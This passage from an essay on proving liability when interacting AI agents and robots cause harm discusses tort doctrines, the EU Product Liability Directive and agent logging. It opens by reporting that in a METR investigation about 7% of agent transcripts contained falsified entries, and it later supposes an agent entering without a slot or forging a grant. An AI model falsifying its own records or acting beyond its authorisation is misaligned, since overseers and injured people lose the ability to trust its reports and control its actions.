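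The investigators were less sure of the details. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators never learned why. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

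OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report discloses any other important removals. OpenAI and METR also agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which is what a court would most need to know to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

All this evidence belonged to one company, which cooperated. At the crossing, three companies with opposing interests would hold the evidence. A collision between two robots is much simpler to analyze, but few injured people could pay for anything like METR's analysis, which used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

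METR has separately called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory investigations of serious incidents, with the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board. Compulsory investigations would help the pedestrian more than voluntary cooperation, because a slot service facing a $600,000 claim is unlikely to invite investigators in.

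### What courts can infer when the proof is missing

Sometimes a court will infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the English court held that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the owner had to explain. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, but at the crossing three companies each controlled part of it.

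The Supreme Court of California relaxed that requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, and called on them to explain their conduct. Similarly, the companies know what their systems did and the pedestrian can't. But many courts have confined *Ybarra* to medical cases, where the defendants had all taken responsibility for the patient. The slot service never took on that kind of responsibility for the pedestrian.

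*Summers v. Tice* (1948), from the same court, deals with a narrower gap in proof. Two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court made each hunter liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. This would help a pedestrian who could show that both robots should have stopped, but not which one hit them. It wouldn't help if the dispute was whether the service had issued two grants or Firm B's agent had forged one, because both hunters had been careless, and here one of the two may have done nothing wrong.

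*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. Decades later, some of their daughters blamed it for their cancer. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and the daughters usually couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it hadn't made the pills the mother took. A company with 10% of the market would owe $100,000 of a $1 million loss.

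Dividing a loss by market share could be useful if ten companies sold identical copies of a faulty scheduling program and nobody could tell whose copy had issued a grant. It makes little sense when the parties are a slot service and a delivery firm, which do different jobs and have both been identified.

### The EU's rules on disclosure and proof

The European Union's Product Liability Directive goes further, but only for claims about products. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a log with a million lines.

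If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* points out that it is not yet clear whether a minor technical breach would trigger this presumption, or only the absence of key information. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, and granting the same slot twice looks like such a malfunction.

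Another presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the defect or its link to the harm remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link, or both. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The disclosure rule in Article 9 has two gaps. It covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never kept a log has nothing to hand over and may escape the presumption. It also applies only to defendants, so a pedestrian who sues just the maker of Firm A's robot can't use it to get the slot service's records, although national rules of procedure may offer another way.

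These tools supply different kinds of missing proof, so they vary in how well they fit harm that comes from an interaction. In case 3, the standard has no rule on when a slot expires, and everyone followed the standard:

| Rule | What it supplies | Case 1 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from the accident | Carelessness | Useful if the court accepts shared control | Weak, because careful companies might have had the same collision |
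| *Summers* | Which careless party caused the harm | Useful if both robots should have stopped | None, unless the parties were careless |
| *Sindell* | Which maker supplied an identical product | Rarely useful | None |
| EU presumptions | A defect, its link to the harm, or both | Strong if the slot software is a product | The best of the four, because nobody has to have been careless |

The American rules mostly help identify the right defendant among people who behaved badly, so they are of little use in case 3. The EU court would instead ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires the court to consider any failure to do so. Slot software that lets two robots meet has failed at its purpose, even if it ran as designed.

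### Making companies keep the evidence

Srinivasan argues that much of the technology for tracing agents exists but a law requiring companies to use it is missing. The open-source project OpenTelemetry, for example, has published common formats for recording an agent's actions, tool calls and decisions. With a shared format, a court's expert could line up the records of Firm A, Firm B and the service without translating each one first.

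The US government has so far relied on voluntary standards. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In its call for comments, NIST (2026) also asked about auditing and about non-repudiation, which the proposed American drone rules would require.

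The NIST concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. If the project goes ahead, it should produce a practical guide using commercially available products (Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity, followed in October. The pedestrian could use a reliable identity to find out whose agent sent the robot, but not whether the agent had looked first.

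*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, comes closer to accident investigation. "Super intelligence" is the government's term here for advanced AI. The document's ten voluntary practices include collecting and keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The practices are mainly for companies that train or test powerful agents, and an event counts as an incident only if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Firm B's agent entering without a slot in case 2 might qualify. The double grant in case 1 would not, because both agents did what they were told.

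Ramírez wants drones to have "digital black boxes", complete and tamper-proof records of the data that drones, traffic services and air traffic control exchange. He says no liability regime can work without them, and suggests building them with cloud storage, shared ledgers or compulsory retention. Airliners carry their recorders on board, but several companies, perhaps in several countries, hold the evidence about a drone, so someone has to decide who stores it and who vouches for it. The records would also have to be kept for longer than the minimum of 30 days in EU drone rules, because an injured person has three years to sue over a defective product.

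A duty to keep records needs a penalty for breaking it, because under a fault-based rule a careless company is often better off without a log. American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side, so careless deletion isn't enough. A legislature could instead require courts to presume that the slot service was at fault if it can't produce a record the law required it to keep. This would also close the first gap in the EU's disclosure rule.

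### Privacy, secrets and cost

Handoff logs would reveal information about people who have nothing to do with an accident. A list of slots and robots shows which streets get deliveries and when, and the cameras film everyone who walks past. Storing all this centrally would attract thieves and make surveillance easy. The companies could instead keep the contents themselves and file only a fingerprint of each record with an outside body, much as the Agent Name Service draft proposes for its log of registrations. The fingerprint would expose later changes but not an entry that was false from the start, so the other companies' copies would still matter.

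Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies often suggest. Firm A has good reason to hide its routes and customers from Firm B, but the court needs only a few minutes of data about one crossing. Article 9 limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets the court take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. A judge could let an independent expert read the file and show Firm B only the conclusions.

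The cost of the log depends mostly on whether it includes video. If the service handles 10,000 crossings a day and each record takes two kilobytes, a year of records fills about 7 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars to store. Adding 15 megabytes of video per crossing brings the total to about 55 terabytes. The firms could delete most video after a few days and keep only the footage of crossings where a robot braked hard or hit something, which a firm with five robots could manage.

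None of this is enough to decide from a log who is responsible. Burgess proposes a rule that the agent receiving a service is responsible for choosing to accept it, so responsibility tends to lie with the last party to make a choice. This is a poor rule for a service that exists so that others can rely on it, because in case 1 it would put much of the loss on firms that accepted a grant they had no way to check. However, Burgess leaves providers responsible for serious bugs, and a double grant is surely one.

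Full logs would settle almost every factual dispute in case 3, but the pedestrian might still lose because the logs would show three companies following the standard. Logs from earlier months could matter more. If they showed that forty delayed robots had overrun their slots without hitting anyone, the service could no longer argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Neither could the standards body, if the service had passed those reports on to it.
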